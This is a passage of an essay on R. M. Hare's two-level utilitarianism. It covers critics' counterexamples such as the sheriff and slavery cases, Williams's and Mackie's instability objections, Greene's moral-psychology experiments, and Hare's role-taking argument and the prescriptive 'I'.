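The sheriff in the story is different, because the critic stipulates that he is right about everything. "Do not ask me how", Hare remarks of the sheriff's knowledge. But if we accept the stipulation, Hare's theory implies that the sheriff ought to hang the man. McDonough explains that Hare has two senses of "right". An act is definitively right if the archangel, who has perfect knowledge, would choose it in that case, and prima facie right if it follows from well-chosen everyday principles. The hanging is definitively right but prima facie wrong. A sheriff of good character will refuse, and Hare has to say that his good character has led him to do the wrong thing.

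Hare thought that the horror people feel at the hanging does not count against this conclusion. He argued that people's common intuitions are sound because they give acceptable guidance in common cases, so it is good that people have these intuitions and feel guilty when they go against them. Anyone brought up well will be revolted by the hanging, however unusual the circumstances, and a utilitarian should expect this.

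He said the same about an example from Bernard Williams, his former pupil. A traveller finds a captain about to have twenty innocent men shot. The captain offers to let nineteen go if the traveller will shoot one himself. Hare observes that even Williams seems to think shooting the man might be right. Hare thinks Williams has shown only that decent people would reach this conclusion with great repugnance, which a utilitarian can accept. This is a fair reply to an argument from repugnance alone. But part of Williams's complaint was that utilitarians wrongly leave out the fact that the traveller himself would be doing the killing. A utilitarian can predict the traveller's repugnance without giving that fact any weight.

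### The difference from rule utilitarianism

Hare resembles a rule utilitarian because he judges everyday principles by what happens when people hold them, but the two can judge the same act differently. A typical rule utilitarian would say that the sheriff who refuses to frame the man acts rightly, even though several others die. Hare approves of the sheriff's principles and character, but he judges the act itself by its results.

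The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Hare can assess principles in this way and remain an act utilitarian. Adopting a principle and resolving to keep it are mental acts, and they have consequences like any other acts. The best principle to adopt may occasionally forbid the best thing to do, just as it may be best to set an alarm for six every morning even though sleeping until seven would sometimes turn out better.

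Frey describes how philosophers in the 1960s and 1970s produced many kinds of rule utilitarianism, hoping to avoid the defects of the older theory. Critics replied that the new theories collapsed into act utilitarianism, because a rule utilitarian has reason to add every beneficial exception to his rules until they require the same acts as act utilitarianism.

A rule utilitarian can stop this process by considering the effects of people accepting the rules as well as the effects of following them exactly. Complicated rules are hard to learn and easy to abuse, so at some point another exception does more harm than good. The American philosopher Richard Brandt defended this kind of rule utilitarianism. But its defenders have to explain why someone should keep a rule even when they know for certain that breaking it would do more good. Hare avoids this problem because he thinks such a person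 ought to break the rule, though he adds that people can hardly ever know this.

Hare accepts both act and rule utilitarianism, but at different levels. Critical thinking is act-utilitarian, while everyday thinking follows the general rules that rule utilitarians recommend. Because he keeps act utilitarianism at the critical level, his theory still faces the counterexamples that led many philosophers to prefer rules.

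### Slavery and rights

In "What Is Wrong with Slavery" (1979), Hare invents a counterexample. *Slaves and Citizens* (2009), the online edition of a 1985 reply to Hare, summarizes it. On the imaginary island of Juba, a benevolent elite runs established slave plantations for the good of all, without cruel or unusual punishments. The people of neighbouring Camaica are free but so poor that they regularly try to become slaves in Juba. Hare accepts that in such circumstances it could be right not to abolish slavery.

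Hare, who had done forced labour as a prisoner of war, argued that such circumstances are very unlikely, given what human beings are like. Masters with that much power over other people would probably not treat them humanely, and the power would gradually corrupt their moral sense until the system lost whatever advantages it had. A principle that condemned slavery except where it benefited everyone would encourage every slaveholder to claim that his own plantation was the exception. He concluded that people do better to believe that slavery is wrong and to be horrified by it.

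This is a convincing argument for opposing slavery in the real world, but a less convincing account of why slavery is wrong. On Hare's view, slavery is wrong because in practice it makes people more miserable, and the violation of a fundamental right is not a further reason. An opponent can agree that Camaicans might be better off in Juba and still think that the slaves have a complaint against anyone who owns them. The Camaicans' willingness to become slaves may show only how bad their poverty is. The example also considers only a narrow set of options. If Juba's rulers are as kind and competent as Hare supposes, it is unclear why they could not free the slaves and keep running the plantations with paid workers.

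Hare thought rights were important. In his reply to Mackie in Frey's collection, he imagines that Tom is consumed with desire for Ann, while she has only a slight preference not to sleep with him just now. If only the strength of these desires counted, Tom's would outweigh Ann's. Hare nevertheless holds that Ann has a right to refuse and that the law should protect it. A critical thinker with equal concern for everyone asks which rights, if generally accepted, would do most to give everyone a fair chance. These include a right over one's own body, even though upholding it in this case means showing more concern for Ann than for Tom.

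Hare doubted that Mackie's theory differed from his own. Mackie allowed that the particular rights on his list could conflict and give way. That left equal concern and respect as the only right that was more than prima facie, and Hare thought his own theory already secured it. But the disagreement about Ann remains. Hare derives her right from the good that results when people accept it. Many people would say that she may refuse Tom simply because it is her body, even if accepting her right did no good.

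### Whether the counterexamples are evidence

Hare's treatment of all these cases depends on the claim that people's moral feelings about them do not show what is right. People learned to be horrified by the hanging of innocent men because the horror serves them well in ordinary life, so they would feel it about the sheriff whether or not the hanging was right. Similarly, someone who has learned to judge distances in clear air may misjudge them in fog, however confident he feels.

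This gives people a reason to distrust the intuition, but it does not show that the intuition is mistaken. A follower of Ross could say that people are horrified because an innocent man has a claim not to be hanged, whatever the mob may do. This explanation and Hare's predict the same horror, so choosing between them requires some other reason to accept or reject utilitarianism. Hare's reason for accepting it is his argument from the meaning of "ought" and from role-taking. His answer to the sheriff case depends on that argument, because his explanation of people's horror cannot make up for a flaw in it.

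Another worry is that Hare lets no example count against him. When an example is realistic, he says that its full consequences will usually support the ordinary moral view. If a critic then stipulates that those consequences don't occur, he says that ordinary moral feelings are no guide to such a strange case. Together these replies protect utilitarianism from almost any objection based on its moral conclusions.

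The comparison with seat belts makes this protection look more reasonable than it is. A driver who refuses to wear a belt because of one freak accident is making a mistake about what to do, whereas the critic who describes the sheriff usually agrees with Hare about what real sheriffs should do and disagrees about why. The critic removes the usual bad consequences to see whether the hanging would still be wrong, much as a physicist drops a feather in a vacuum to see how it falls without air resistance. Such unusual cases can still help explain ordinary ones. If the hanging would be wrong even without the bad consequences, then those consequences are not the whole reason for not hanging innocent men in ordinary towns.

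Hare can accept imaginary cases, and he has to, because his own argument about the creditor who wants to jail his debtor imagines that the two have changed places. But he rejects using trained feelings to judge such cases. He would tell the critic to ask, "What could I prescribe for the sheriff's town if I might be any of the people in it, including the man on the gallows and the suspects the mob would kill?" Someone could refuse to accept the hanging on those terms, so critical thinking does test the utilitarian answer. Whether he could refuse consistently depends on whether role-taking commits him to weighing everyone's preferences equally and adding them up.

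The theory is also open to factual challenge, because Hare's condemnation of slavery depends on a prediction about how masters behave. History amply supports that prediction, but if some other institution that people find abhorrent worked well in practice, he would have to defend it or give up the theory.

McDonough questions whether the awkward cases are as rare as Hare suggests. He argues that everyday principles often conflict and that some new problems fall under no principle, so people will have to think as act utilitarians much more often than Hare allows. He mentions AIDS, world hunger and the control of schools in multicultural societies. He may well be right about how often people need critical thinking, but this does not show that such thinking often leads to shocking conclusions. When two principles conflict, as they do for the father with the picnic, there is a decent case for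 each option, so a calculation that favours one will rarely seem monstrous.

The harder cases for Hare are realistic ones where a single clear principle forbids the act that appears best on a utilitarian calculation. A health official might have good evidence that telling the public about a vaccine's rare side effects will lead many people to refuse it, and that some of them will die. Hare could reply that the public would eventually discover that the side effects had been hidden and stop trusting health officials, which would lead to more deaths than the deception had prevented. This prediction is quite likely to be right, but someone who thinks the official owes people the truth would still think so if it were wrong.

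## Whether one person can think at both levels

Suppose the health official believes that she owes the public the truth about the vaccine, and has also read Hare. She now also believes that this conviction is worth having because officials who share it bring about better results. Several philosophers have argued that nobody can hold both beliefs steadily, because the second undermines the first. If they are right, a reflective person could not live by Hare's theory, even if each level looks sensible on its own.

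Under Hare's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it can be right for people to assent to principles whose contents the theory cannot endorse. Thinking critically, the official would conclude that she should hold the principle "Never deceive the public", but she would not accept it as the last word on when deception is wrong. This involves more than using an approximation, since a surveyor who rounds his figures in the field and corrects them in the office gives up no conviction when he does so. The official could avoid the conflict by forgetting the theory while at work, but Hare expected the same person to learn both ways of thinking.

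### Dispositions as ways of seeing

Bernard Williams pressed this objection twice. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he begins by saying that an indirect utilitarian like Hare values a good disposition such as loyalty as a device for producing certain actions, which in turn produce welfare. This is a view of loyalty from outside. The loyal person herself has to treat loyalty as valuable in itself, because the disposition includes feelings and judgements as well as actions. The utilitarian needs her to see it this way, and not purely as a device, since someone who stood by her friends only as a means to the general welfare would be a less dependable friend.

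A colleague might ask a woman to reveal, for the good of their department, what a friend told her in confidence. She would see this as a request to betray her friend, and would hardly see the department's gain as a reason to do it. An archangel would see preferences of various strengths, including her friend's, and would see her reluctance as a tool that usually guides her well. In his 1988 essay "The Structure of Hare's Theory", Williams argues that she cannot combine these two views. He describes responses like hers as "a way of seeing the situation" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), not merely a mechanism for producing the best outcome in confusing conditions.

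Williams rejected the obvious defence, that the woman can do the two kinds of thinking at different times and keep critical thinking for Hare's "cool hour". He found it artificial to suppose that a thorough commitment to friendship could alternate with such alien reflections, depending on whether one was calm or busy. On Monday she remembers what she concluded on Sunday, and she would need "some kind of willed forgetting" to stop it from unnerving her when her colleague presses her. She also doesn't step out of her life to theorize, since she still has the same friends when she examines her loyalty on Sunday.

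Williams also doubted that anyone can examine all of their dispositions from outside without relying on some of them. He compared reflection to repairing a ship at sea, an image he took from Otto Neurath. We can question some of our beliefs while holding others constant, but we cannot question them all at once. This conflicts with Hare's rule that critical thinking may use no moral intuitions. It does not refute the rule, because Hare claimed that critical thinking can rely instead on facts about preferences and the logic of moral words. Whether these are enough depends on his argument from role-taking.

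Thomas Nagel, reviewing *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, worried more about whether Hare had explained everyday morality correctly. He agreed that the two levels answer many of the objections that rely on bizarre cases, but he thought Hare makes the immediacy of loyalty and honesty "a kind of illusion". Someone who refuses to betray a person who trusted him takes that trust as his reason, whereas for Hare the refusal is ultimately justified because a fairly inflexible disposition not to betray people is useful. Nagel thought this diagnosis would convince only those who already accept that impartiality is the only source of moral justification.

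Star, in *Two levels of moral thinking*, quotes a similar complaint from Williams's 1988 essay. Williams wrote that the more superficial and instrumental Hare's theory makes ordinary reactions, "the fewer appearances it saves". The theory then describes what people might usefully feel instead of explaining what they do feel. Hare could accept this, because he was trying to say how people should think and did not promise to preserve their view of their own reasons. But he could then no longer argue for his theory on the grounds that it makes sense of everyday morality as people experience it.

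### When the levels disagree

J. L. Mackie also raised the instability objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes through a person testing her commitment to an everyday principle. The principle seems absolute to her, and she has to avoid thinking about the fact that critical thinking could never endorse such an absolute principle. She is most likely to remember this when she wants to break the principle, which is when she most needs to keep it out of mind.

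Hare discussed a case of Williams's in which a father escapes from a crashed aircraft that has caught fire. His son is still inside, and so is a distinguished surgeon who could save many of the injured passengers and many more people later. The father has time to rescue only one. McDonough reports that Hare's first response, as with the sheriff, was that the father would hardly ever know enough. But even if he did, he has rightly learned to put his family first, and he will probably rescue his son.

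McDonough calls this result "schizophrenic", meaning that it divides the father against himself. In the sheriff's case, an observer could praise the man's character while judging that he did the wrong thing. The father has to judge both that he himself acted wrongly and that he would be a worse person if he had been able to act otherwise. These judgements are consistent, since one is about his act and the other about his character. But they give him no stable answer if he asks, at the scene, which of the two he should go by.

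William Frankena, an American philosopher who contributed to *Hare and Critics* (1988), which also includes Williams's essay, identified the archangel's verdict on each particular act as the theory's ultimate standard. Everyday principles therefore get their authority only from those verdicts. If a person believes she can tell what the archangel would say, only doubt about her own judgement can keep her from breaking the principle.

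In his replies to the contributors, Hare brought critical thinking closer to daily life. He told Frankena that almost every act trains the person who does it. Someone who is impatient with a fool should check himself, both because his impatience did less good on that occasion and because he is getting into a bad habit. So people should end up applying act-utilitarian thinking, to some degree, to "pretty well all" of their acts. Hare told T. M. Scanlon that critical thinking completes the moral thought that begins at the intuitive level. But he told the economist John Harsanyi that human beings facing real risk and uncertainty should normally decide at the intuitive level.

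These replies fit together if people use critical thinking mostly to monitor their habits and seldom to make decisions. That is a believable picture of a thoughtful person, but anyone who accepts it can no longer defend Hare by saying that the two kinds of thinking happen at different times. McDonough concludes that Hare's agents cannot alternate between archangel and prole, because they have to be both at once.

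J. O. Urmson, an Oxford philosopher also writing in the volume, thought that the two levels left out a way of thinking in which people weigh various considerations without following a rule blindly or working out which option satisfies the most preferences. He denied that the father with the picnic faces a conflict between two rules, since hardly anyone has a rule about showing friends round the colleges. He thought that many considerations were relevant, none of them decisive, and that the general welfare was only one.

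Hare allowed that in very simple cases a person may feel sure that one principle matters more than another and act on that feeling without thinking critically, but he was generally suspicious of such weighing. He said that experienced jurors can trust their sense of which witnesses are lying because there is a way to find out, perhaps later, whether a witness told the truth. Moral intuition without critical thinking has no such check. The contrast is fair, but critical thinking is not much easier to check. Someone who has tried to think like an archangel can review his facts and logic, but he cannot compare his conclusion with an archangel's.

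### The commander

Hare answered the objection in *Moral Thinking*, before Williams and Mackie had published theirs. He wrote that a commander in battle can think at the same time about "the details of tactics, the overall aim of victory" and the principles of war he learned in training, such as economy of force and concentration of force. The commander can act on these principles while still aiming to win.

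This is a good answer to the claim that a person can think at only one level at a time. People often pursue an aim by following rules while checking how well those rules work. For example, a cook can follow a recipe and taste the sauce along the way to check how it is turning out.

But the commander regards his principles in the way that Williams says a loyal person cannot regard her loyalty. Concentration of force matters to him only because it helps to win battles. If he could win this one by scattering his troops, he would do so and feel no guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the comparison fits rules of thumb, which Hare had said moral principles are not. The hard case is a person whose principle seems to her to matter in itself, and the commander has no such principle.

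An officer's loyalty to his wounded men would be a closer comparison. He may know that armies encourage this loyalty because soldiers fight better when they trust that nobody will abandon them, and he may think that an excellent reason to encourage it. When he goes back for a wounded man, he sees a comrade in danger, and his knowledge of military policy does not interfere. So people can understand what a disposition is good for and still act on it wholeheartedly. It is less clear that the officer could do so if he believed that, apart from the effects on morale, his own man had no more claim on him than any other wounded man on the field. Hare's critical thinker has to believe something very like this, because he gives equal weight to everyone's equally strong preferences.

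Hare has a further reply, based on his view that moral judgements are primarily prescriptions. The loyal person prescribes standing by one's friends, and the critical thinker prescribes that people hold that principle. A person can accept both without contradiction, and they call for different actions only when standing by a friend would do less good than letting him down. That person would contradict himself if loyalty instead included a belief that loyalty is valuable in itself, and he also accepted from critical thinking that it is valuable only as a means.

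This reply answers the charge of inconsistency better than it answers the rest of Williams's case, which concerned what a person notices and what never occurs to her. It also does not cover cases where the two levels prescribe different actions. A person who then follows her everyday principle, knowing that her critical thinking rejects it, acts against her overriding judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this should be as problematic for Hare as clear-eyed weakness of will, which he had always found hard to explain.

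Williams wrote that one "cannot" combine the two views, but his argument shows only that a person who holds both is under strain, and that the strain grows with the number of cases in which the two views lead to different answers. Hare thought such cases were rare. How far people's loyalties survive the belief that loyalty is a useful habit is a psychological question, and neither philosopher could settle it by describing what loyalty feels like.

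### Government House

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whose theory also justified everyday principles by their results, had avoided the strain by giving the two kinds of thinking to different people. Enlightened utilitarians could live by refined rules with many exceptions, but teaching those rules to everyone else might do more harm than good by weakening ordinary morality. Sidgwick concluded that it could be right to do or privately recommend something it would be wrong to advocate openly. He also thought the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

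Williams named this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. In this outlook, a small class understands the real justification of morality and manages everyone else, who obey principles they believe are true without qualification. Williams disliked both the deception and the indifference to social transparency, the hope that a society's ethical practices could survive even if its members understood how they work.

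The charge in its original form does not apply to Hare. He said that everyone has something of both the archangel and the prole, and he published his theory for anyone to read. According to Star, Williams himself accepted that Hare's account improves on Sidgwick's in this respect. When one person fills both roles, nobody rules anybody else, and she can reconsider her principles whenever she has time.

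Williams thought the difficulty then moves inside the person. The willed forgetting she needs replaces the class barrier, keeping what she knows as a theorist from the part of her that has to act. He even gave Government House utilitarianism some credit for realism, because it at least assigned the theorizing to a particular place in society.

Putting both roles in one person also creates a problem that a colonial governor does not have. The governor makes allowances for his subjects' weaknesses, but someone who chooses principles for himself makes allowances for his own. Hare wrote that if he were very saintly, like Albert Schweitzer or Mother Teresa, he might have much more exacting principles than he did. Nagel objected in the London Review of Books that Hare was giving his natural partiality a veto, since more demanding principles would do more good if he accepted them and only his unwillingness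 stood in the way. Hare can fairly reply that a principle nobody will keep does no good. This works well when a parent is deciding what to teach a child, but it is less convincing from a man explaining why he asks so little of himself, because his unwillingness is one of the things he is supposed to be thinking critically about.

The old division also partly survives between people. Hare said in his lecture that those who do not choose their own principles critically must take them from "people whom we trust to be able to do it". Children are always in this position, and so are many adults on questions such as medical ethics. This need not be sinister, since patients trust doctors without belonging to a subject class. The test is whether those who choose the principles are willing to explain their real reasons. Sidgwick's elite sometimes had to refuse, but the parents Hare describes, who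 also teach critical thinking, have no general reason to do so. They would have one if Williams were right that explaining the reasons weakens the principles.

### Everyday thinking as knowledge

Daniel Star accepts much of Williams's criticism of Hare but thinks a different two-level theory could survive it. He wants to reconcile three claims. The first is that people can be virtuous without philosophy. The second is that virtuous people act for good reasons that they recognize, not by luck. The third is that moral philosophers are not wasting their time when they look for fundamental principles that ordinary thinking could not discover. These claims seem to conflict. If the real reasons for action lie in principles that only philosophers can find, other people can do the right thing only by accident. If the reasons lie elsewhere, it is hard to see what the philosophers are looking for.

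Star traces Hare's trouble to his refusal to build on any ordinary moral judgement. Hare feared that such judgements might come from prejudice, and he did not allow that some of them might be knowledge. Star finds it telling that *Moral Thinking* opens with a passage from Plato on the difference between knowledge and right opinion, since the book says very little about moral knowledge and instead discusses knowledge of other people's preferences. The philosopher Michael Ridge pointed out to Star that Hare did let people call moral statements true or false, because part of their meaning is descriptive. Star replies that knowing this part is very different from knowing that one ought to do something.

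In place of Hare's account, Star suggests that everyday moral thinking already includes knowledge, for example that it is always wrong to torture someone merely for fun. He and Stephen Kearns analyse reasons as evidence, so that a fact is a reason for someone to do something exactly when it is evidence that she ought to do it. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for coffee and, on the way, you come across a sick stranger who needs help getting to a hospital. Your promise is evidence that you ought to go on, and the stranger's illness is stronger evidence that you ought to stop. You can know both of these things without knowing which fundamental principle makes it true that you ought to help.

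On this view, a philosopher who later discovers the principle explains what the virtuous person already knew, and does not have to tell him that his reasons were a useful fiction. This removes much of the conflict that Williams described, but Hare could not simply adopt the view. He would have to count ordinary judgements as evidence, and then the common judgement that the sheriff must not hang an innocent man would count against his own theory. Star says he is neutral between moral theories, but he accepts that utilitarianism may be too far from everyday morality to fit his account.

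### Greene's experiments

Some psychologists believe that people have two ways of reaching moral judgements. The best-known research is by Joshua Greene, an American psychologist trained in philosophy. In a study published in the journal *Science* in 2001, he and his colleagues recorded people's brain activity while they considered sixty dilemmas. The study comprised two experiments, each with nine participants. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of throwing the switch and disapprove of pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five.

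The researchers classed dilemmas like the footbridge as "personal" and those like the switch as "impersonal". Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, and less in areas associated with working memory. Participants who approved of a personal harm also took longer to answer than those who rejected it. Greene inferred that those who approved had to overcome a quick emotional reaction to reach the utilitarian answer.

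The evidence from response times did not hold up. In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the difference came from a few dilemmas in which the harm was so hard to justify that almost everyone rejected it quickly. Without those dilemmas, the effect disappeared. Greene accepted the correction but argued that experiments since the original study supported his theory. In one, published in 2008, participants judged dilemmas while watching for a particular digit in a moving stream of numbers. The extra task slowed their utilitarian judgements by about three-quarters of a second but did not slow the others. It did not make utilitarian judgements less common.

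In *Moral Tribes* (2013), Greene compares the moral mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and work well in familiar situations, while the manual mode is slower but can handle new ones. He recommends utilitarian reasoning in manual mode for disputes between groups whose moral feelings differ. This is close to Hare's division of labour between two levels of thinking, including the advice to rely on trained reactions most of the time, and it seems to give the levels a basis in psychology.

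The slow thinking behind "utilitarian" answers resembles Hare's critical thinking less than it seems to. A participant who agrees to push the man off the bridge may have imagined himself in the place of all six people, or he may simply not mind pushing someone. In 2015 Guy Kahane and colleagues reported four studies of people who gave utilitarian answers to such dilemmas. These people were no more likely than others to favour helping distant strangers or making sacrifices themselves, and in one study they gave less money to charity. Whatever slow process produced their answers, it did not show the equal concern for everyone that Hare required of critical thinking.

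Even a perfect fit would not show that the critical level gets the right answers. Suppose the judgement against pushing the man comes from emotion and the judgement in favour comes from calculation. A quick reaction can still respond to something that matters, as when a nurse senses that a patient is in danger before she can say why. People can also calculate slowly from a false premise, and those who "cook" their thinking in their own favour often do it slowly and carefully. Nor is deliberate reasoning unique to utilitarians, since a follower of Kant can also reason at length to the conclusion that nobody may push the man.

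The experiments support utilitarianism only if the difference between pushing a man and throwing a switch is morally irrelevant. The philosopher Selim Berker argued in 2009, in reply to Greene, that no brain scan can show this. Hare would have had to agree, since he held that no set of facts entails an "ought". The experiments also do little to answer Williams's objection. They suggest that people can feel drawn to two answers to one dilemma, which Williams never denied, but they did not test whether someone who comes to regard her loyalty as a useful habit is as loyal a year later.

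## Role-taking: putting oneself in another's place

Hare's case for utilitarianism depends on a claim about what happens to someone who fully grasps what another person is going through. He argues for it in the fifth chapter of *Moral Thinking*, "Another's Sorrow". In the 1963 argument about the creditor and the debtor, the outcome depended on whether B could accept going to prison if he were in A's place. By 1981 Hare thought he could predict B's answer. If B really knows how much A would hate prison, he will be just as strongly against going to prison himself in A's situation.

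Coetzee regards this as the most dramatic change in the development of Hare's argument. Hare had previously claimed that he could defend utilitarianism using only the logic of the moral words. He now added a claim about what it is to know another person's preferences. Rønnow-Rasmussen explains that *Freedom and Reason* had left room for two people to agree about all the facts, make no mistake in logic and still disagree morally, and that Hare hoped the new claim would rule this out. Rønnow-Rasmussen also says that several critics overlook this claim and attack Hare as if his argument relied on universalizability and prescriptivity alone.

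### From knowing to wanting

One of Hare's examples in the chapter is a visit to the dentist, and an extended version can illustrate each step. Suppose a dentist is running late and is tempted to start drilling before the anaesthetic she has injected takes effect. Her patient dreads the pain and wants her to wait ten minutes. The dentist asks herself whether she ought to go ahead.

She first has to find out what the drilling would be like for him. Hare warned that she cannot do this by imagination, which he called "a very common source of error", since people can just as easily imagine feelings that nobody has. She has to use ordinary evidence, such as what the patient tells her, how he flinches, her memories of similar pain, and how much his nervous system resembles hers. Hare had no new answer to the sceptic who asks how she knows that the patient feels anything at all. He relied on the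 old argument from analogy, that beings so like us in other ways probably have similar experiences in similar conditions. He thought almost every part of philosophy needed some solution to this problem, so it was not a particular objection to his theory. He also pointed out that the dentist predicts her own future pain in much the same way, from memory and other people's reports.

Next, Hare requires the dentist to have the patient's pain in mind while she is deciding. Dentists learn as students that drilling an unnumbed tooth hurts, and they can go on believing it for years without thinking about it. For this reason Rønnow-Rasmussen, following the Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson, speaks of "representations" of the pain rather than beliefs about it.

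She also has to imagine being in the chair with the patient's sensitivity, his fear and his wish to wait, just as B had to consider prison with A's wishes rather than his own. Rabinowicz (2009) says in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* that the usual expression, putting oneself in another's "shoes", is misleading because she must take over "not just the shoes but also what they are sitting on".

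Hare claims that if the dentist has done all this, she now wants the drilling to wait in the imaginary case where she is the patient. She really has this preference now, just as she has a preference for catching up with her appointments, although it concerns a situation that will never arise. The preference is about herself, and Hare doesn't claim that she now feels sorry for the patient or wants to spare him. She has reason to let it affect how she treats him only because she has asked what she *ought* to do, and any answer must cover the case in which she is the patient.

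### The principle of conditional reflection

Hare gave this claim no name. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard called it the principle of conditional reflection in his contribution to *Hare and Critics* (1988). Rabinowicz's statement of it comes to this: to the extent that a person fully knows what she would prefer in a hypothetical case, she must now have a preference about that case which has the same direction and the same strength. In *Moral Thinking*, Hare expresses it as a relation between two sentences. If we put the strength of the patient's wish at 8 on some scale, the dentist's versions would be:

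- If I were in his situation, I would prefer, with strength 8, that the drilling should wait.
- I now prefer, with strength 8, that if I were in his situation the drilling should wait.

The first sentence predicts what she would want in a different position, while the second reports what she wants now. Hare holds that if she knows the first is true, and knows what being in that situation would be like, then the second must be true as well.

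Hare's claim is about what the dentist wants now, though it is easily confused with a much weaker claim about what she can know. Nobody doubts that she can know that her patient wants her to wait. She can also know that she would want the same in his place, since she would then have his wishes. But neither piece of knowledge seems to require her to want anything now. A historian may know that a medieval monk longed to be walled up in a cell, and that anyone exactly like the monk would long for it too, without having any wish about the matter. Hare says that if the historian fully knows what the monk's longing was like, he does want to have the cell, on the supposition that he himself were the monk.

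Hare considers the connection a conceptual truth, one that follows from the meanings of the words and that no experiment could refute. He limits the principle to "know" in the sense that moral thinking demands. He needs the connection to be this strong because he wants critical thinking to use only logic and facts. If people who knew each other's preferences merely tended to acquire matching ones, someone who failed to do so would be unusual but would not have made a mistake.

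Gibbard separated the principle of conditional reflection from universalizability and prescriptivity, which made it possible to ask how much the principle contributes. Universalizability and prescriptivity together commit the dentist to wanting something for the case in which she is the patient, but they do not determine what. The principle gives her the patient's preference, but does not remove any preference she already has about being in his place. Suppose she admires toughness so much that she wants anyone in that chair, including herself, to put up with the pain. She would then have two opposed preferences about the same imaginary case. Gibbard and Hare discussed a similar problem about archangels with idiosyncratic preferences. Full knowledge would give all the archangels the same acquired preferences, but that does not settle whether they would agree if each began with a peculiar preference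 of its own.

### The prescriptive "I"

Hare still had to explain how knowledge could guarantee a preference. He counted preferences as prescriptions and held that facts alone never entail a prescription, so the principle would contradict his own view if the dentist's knowledge of her patient were purely factual. He replied that the thought "that would be me" is not purely factual.

Suppose the dentist has her own appointment on Thursday, with a colleague. She can describe the woman who will be in the chair by her brain, memories and personality, and Hare accepted that the word "I" is attached to such properties in varying degrees. But when she thinks of that woman as herself, she already wants her not to suffer. It would be very strange for her to say, "The woman in the chair on Thursday will be me, and I don't mind at all whether she is in agony." Hare suggested that "I" is partly prescriptive,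 so that calling someone "I" expresses a concern that their preferences be satisfied.

He then applied the same idea to imaginary cases. If the dentist supposes that the person in the patient's place would be herself, she is already prescribing that this person should get what he wants, other things being equal. So she acquires the preference in thinking of the patient's position as hers, rather than deriving it from a fact she has first established. This is why Hare could deny that he was deducing prescriptions from facts about what other people prefer.

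The appointment example supports a weaker claim than Hare needs. He writes that by calling a person "I" he expresses "at least a considerably greater concern" for that person's preferences than for other people's. Someone who puts off dental treatment for years may fit this description, because he cares more about his own future toothache than about a stranger's, but he cares much less about it now than he will when he has it. The principle of conditional reflection requires his present preference to be as strong as the one he will have then, and calling his future self "I" doesn't seem to guarantee that.

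The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related difficulty about how far the dentist must identify with her patient. If "I" were fully prescriptive, she would have to endorse whatever the patient wants for the case where she is the patient. She could then never judge that dentists ought to cause such a patient pain if he was firmly against it, even to save his life. Hare needs a weaker requirement, that she give the patient's preferences some weight, and exactly as much as she gives those of any other position she might occupy. The Encyclopedia questions how he can prove that the meanings of "ought" and "I" require exactly this.

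It is also unclear which of the patient's preferences the dentist takes on when she thinks of him as "I". He may want his neighbours to give up eating meat, though he would never know whether they had. If she takes on all his preferences, she takes on this one. The Encyclopedia describes a "sympathetic" use of "I" that would cover only a person's preferences about his own experiences, and an "egocentric" use that would also cover wishes such as the pharaoh Cheops's desire for a grand funeral. Either might suit a utilitarian for some purposes. But ordinary English does not show which use gives the meaning of "I", and Hare had promised to derive his theory from meanings.

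Other critics reject the claim about meaning altogether. In *'Objective Prescriptions', A Possible 'Patch' for Universal Prescriptivism*, Sobel thinks the theory would gain a great deal if Hare's argument worked, but he denies that its premises are true simply because of what "ought" and "I" mean. Rønnow-Rasmussen mainly objects that Hare uses "prescriptive" inconsistently with his earlier work. Prescriptive statements in *The Language of Morals* entail commands, but "I am in the waiting room" does not appear to entail a command to anyone. If "I" is prescriptive, it must be so in a new sense, which Hare's earlier arguments about "ought" cannot support.

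### "If I were Napoleon"

Some philosophers doubted whether anyone could perform the act of imagination that Hare requires. In 1965 C. C. W. Taylor argued that Smith can imagine what he himself would feel in Napoleon's position, and can imagine what Napoleon felt, but cannot imagine *being* Napoleon, because nothing would count as a situation in which Smith was Napoleon. Hare's argument requires such a situation. The dentist can picture herself in the chair and can picture how much the patient will suffer, but there must also be a case in which she has all the patient's characteristics and is still herself. In 1974 Harry Silverstein doubted that people could imagine being animals, and he found it just as unintelligible to imagine playing the role of a person whose background and desires were very different from one's own.

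Hare replied that "I", unlike a name, refers to whoever is speaking and implies nothing else about them, except perhaps that they are a person. He was not sure even of that, because everyone would understand a notice on a stove saying "I am hot". To use the name "Jones", a speaker has to associate it with some properties that identify Jones, so it may be contradictory to suppose that Jones has all of Napoleon's properties instead. Jones can therefore say "If I were Napoleon" without contradicting himself, even if "If Jones were Napoleon" makes no sense.

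The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Hare could have relied on a less strange kind of imagining. A person can imagine what it was like to be Napoleon without supposing that he himself is Napoleon, and this may be enough to give him mixed feelings about the outcome of Waterloo. Hare's argument needed more, because someone who says that all men like Napoleon ought to be defeated risks nothing unless he is prescribing something for himself. Hare therefore insisted that "I might be Napoleon" is true, and that a world in which he was Napoleon would differ from this one despite having all the same universal properties. He was even willing to consider situations in which he was a mountain or a tree, but he thought these were idle because he could not care what happened to him if he were one.

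### Vendler's objection

In *Hare and Critics*, the philosopher Zeno Vendler agreed with Hare that "I" has no descriptive content. He compared the "I" to an empty frame of consciousness that any set of experiences could fill. When the dentist imagines being her patient, she represents his experiences without moving anything of herself into his body, and she is still thinking about the actual surgery and the two people in it. Hare had said that the actual situation and the reversed one are two situations, which differ only in which individuals occupy the two roles. Vendler concluded instead that there is one situation, which the dentist can look at from her own perspective or from the patient's.

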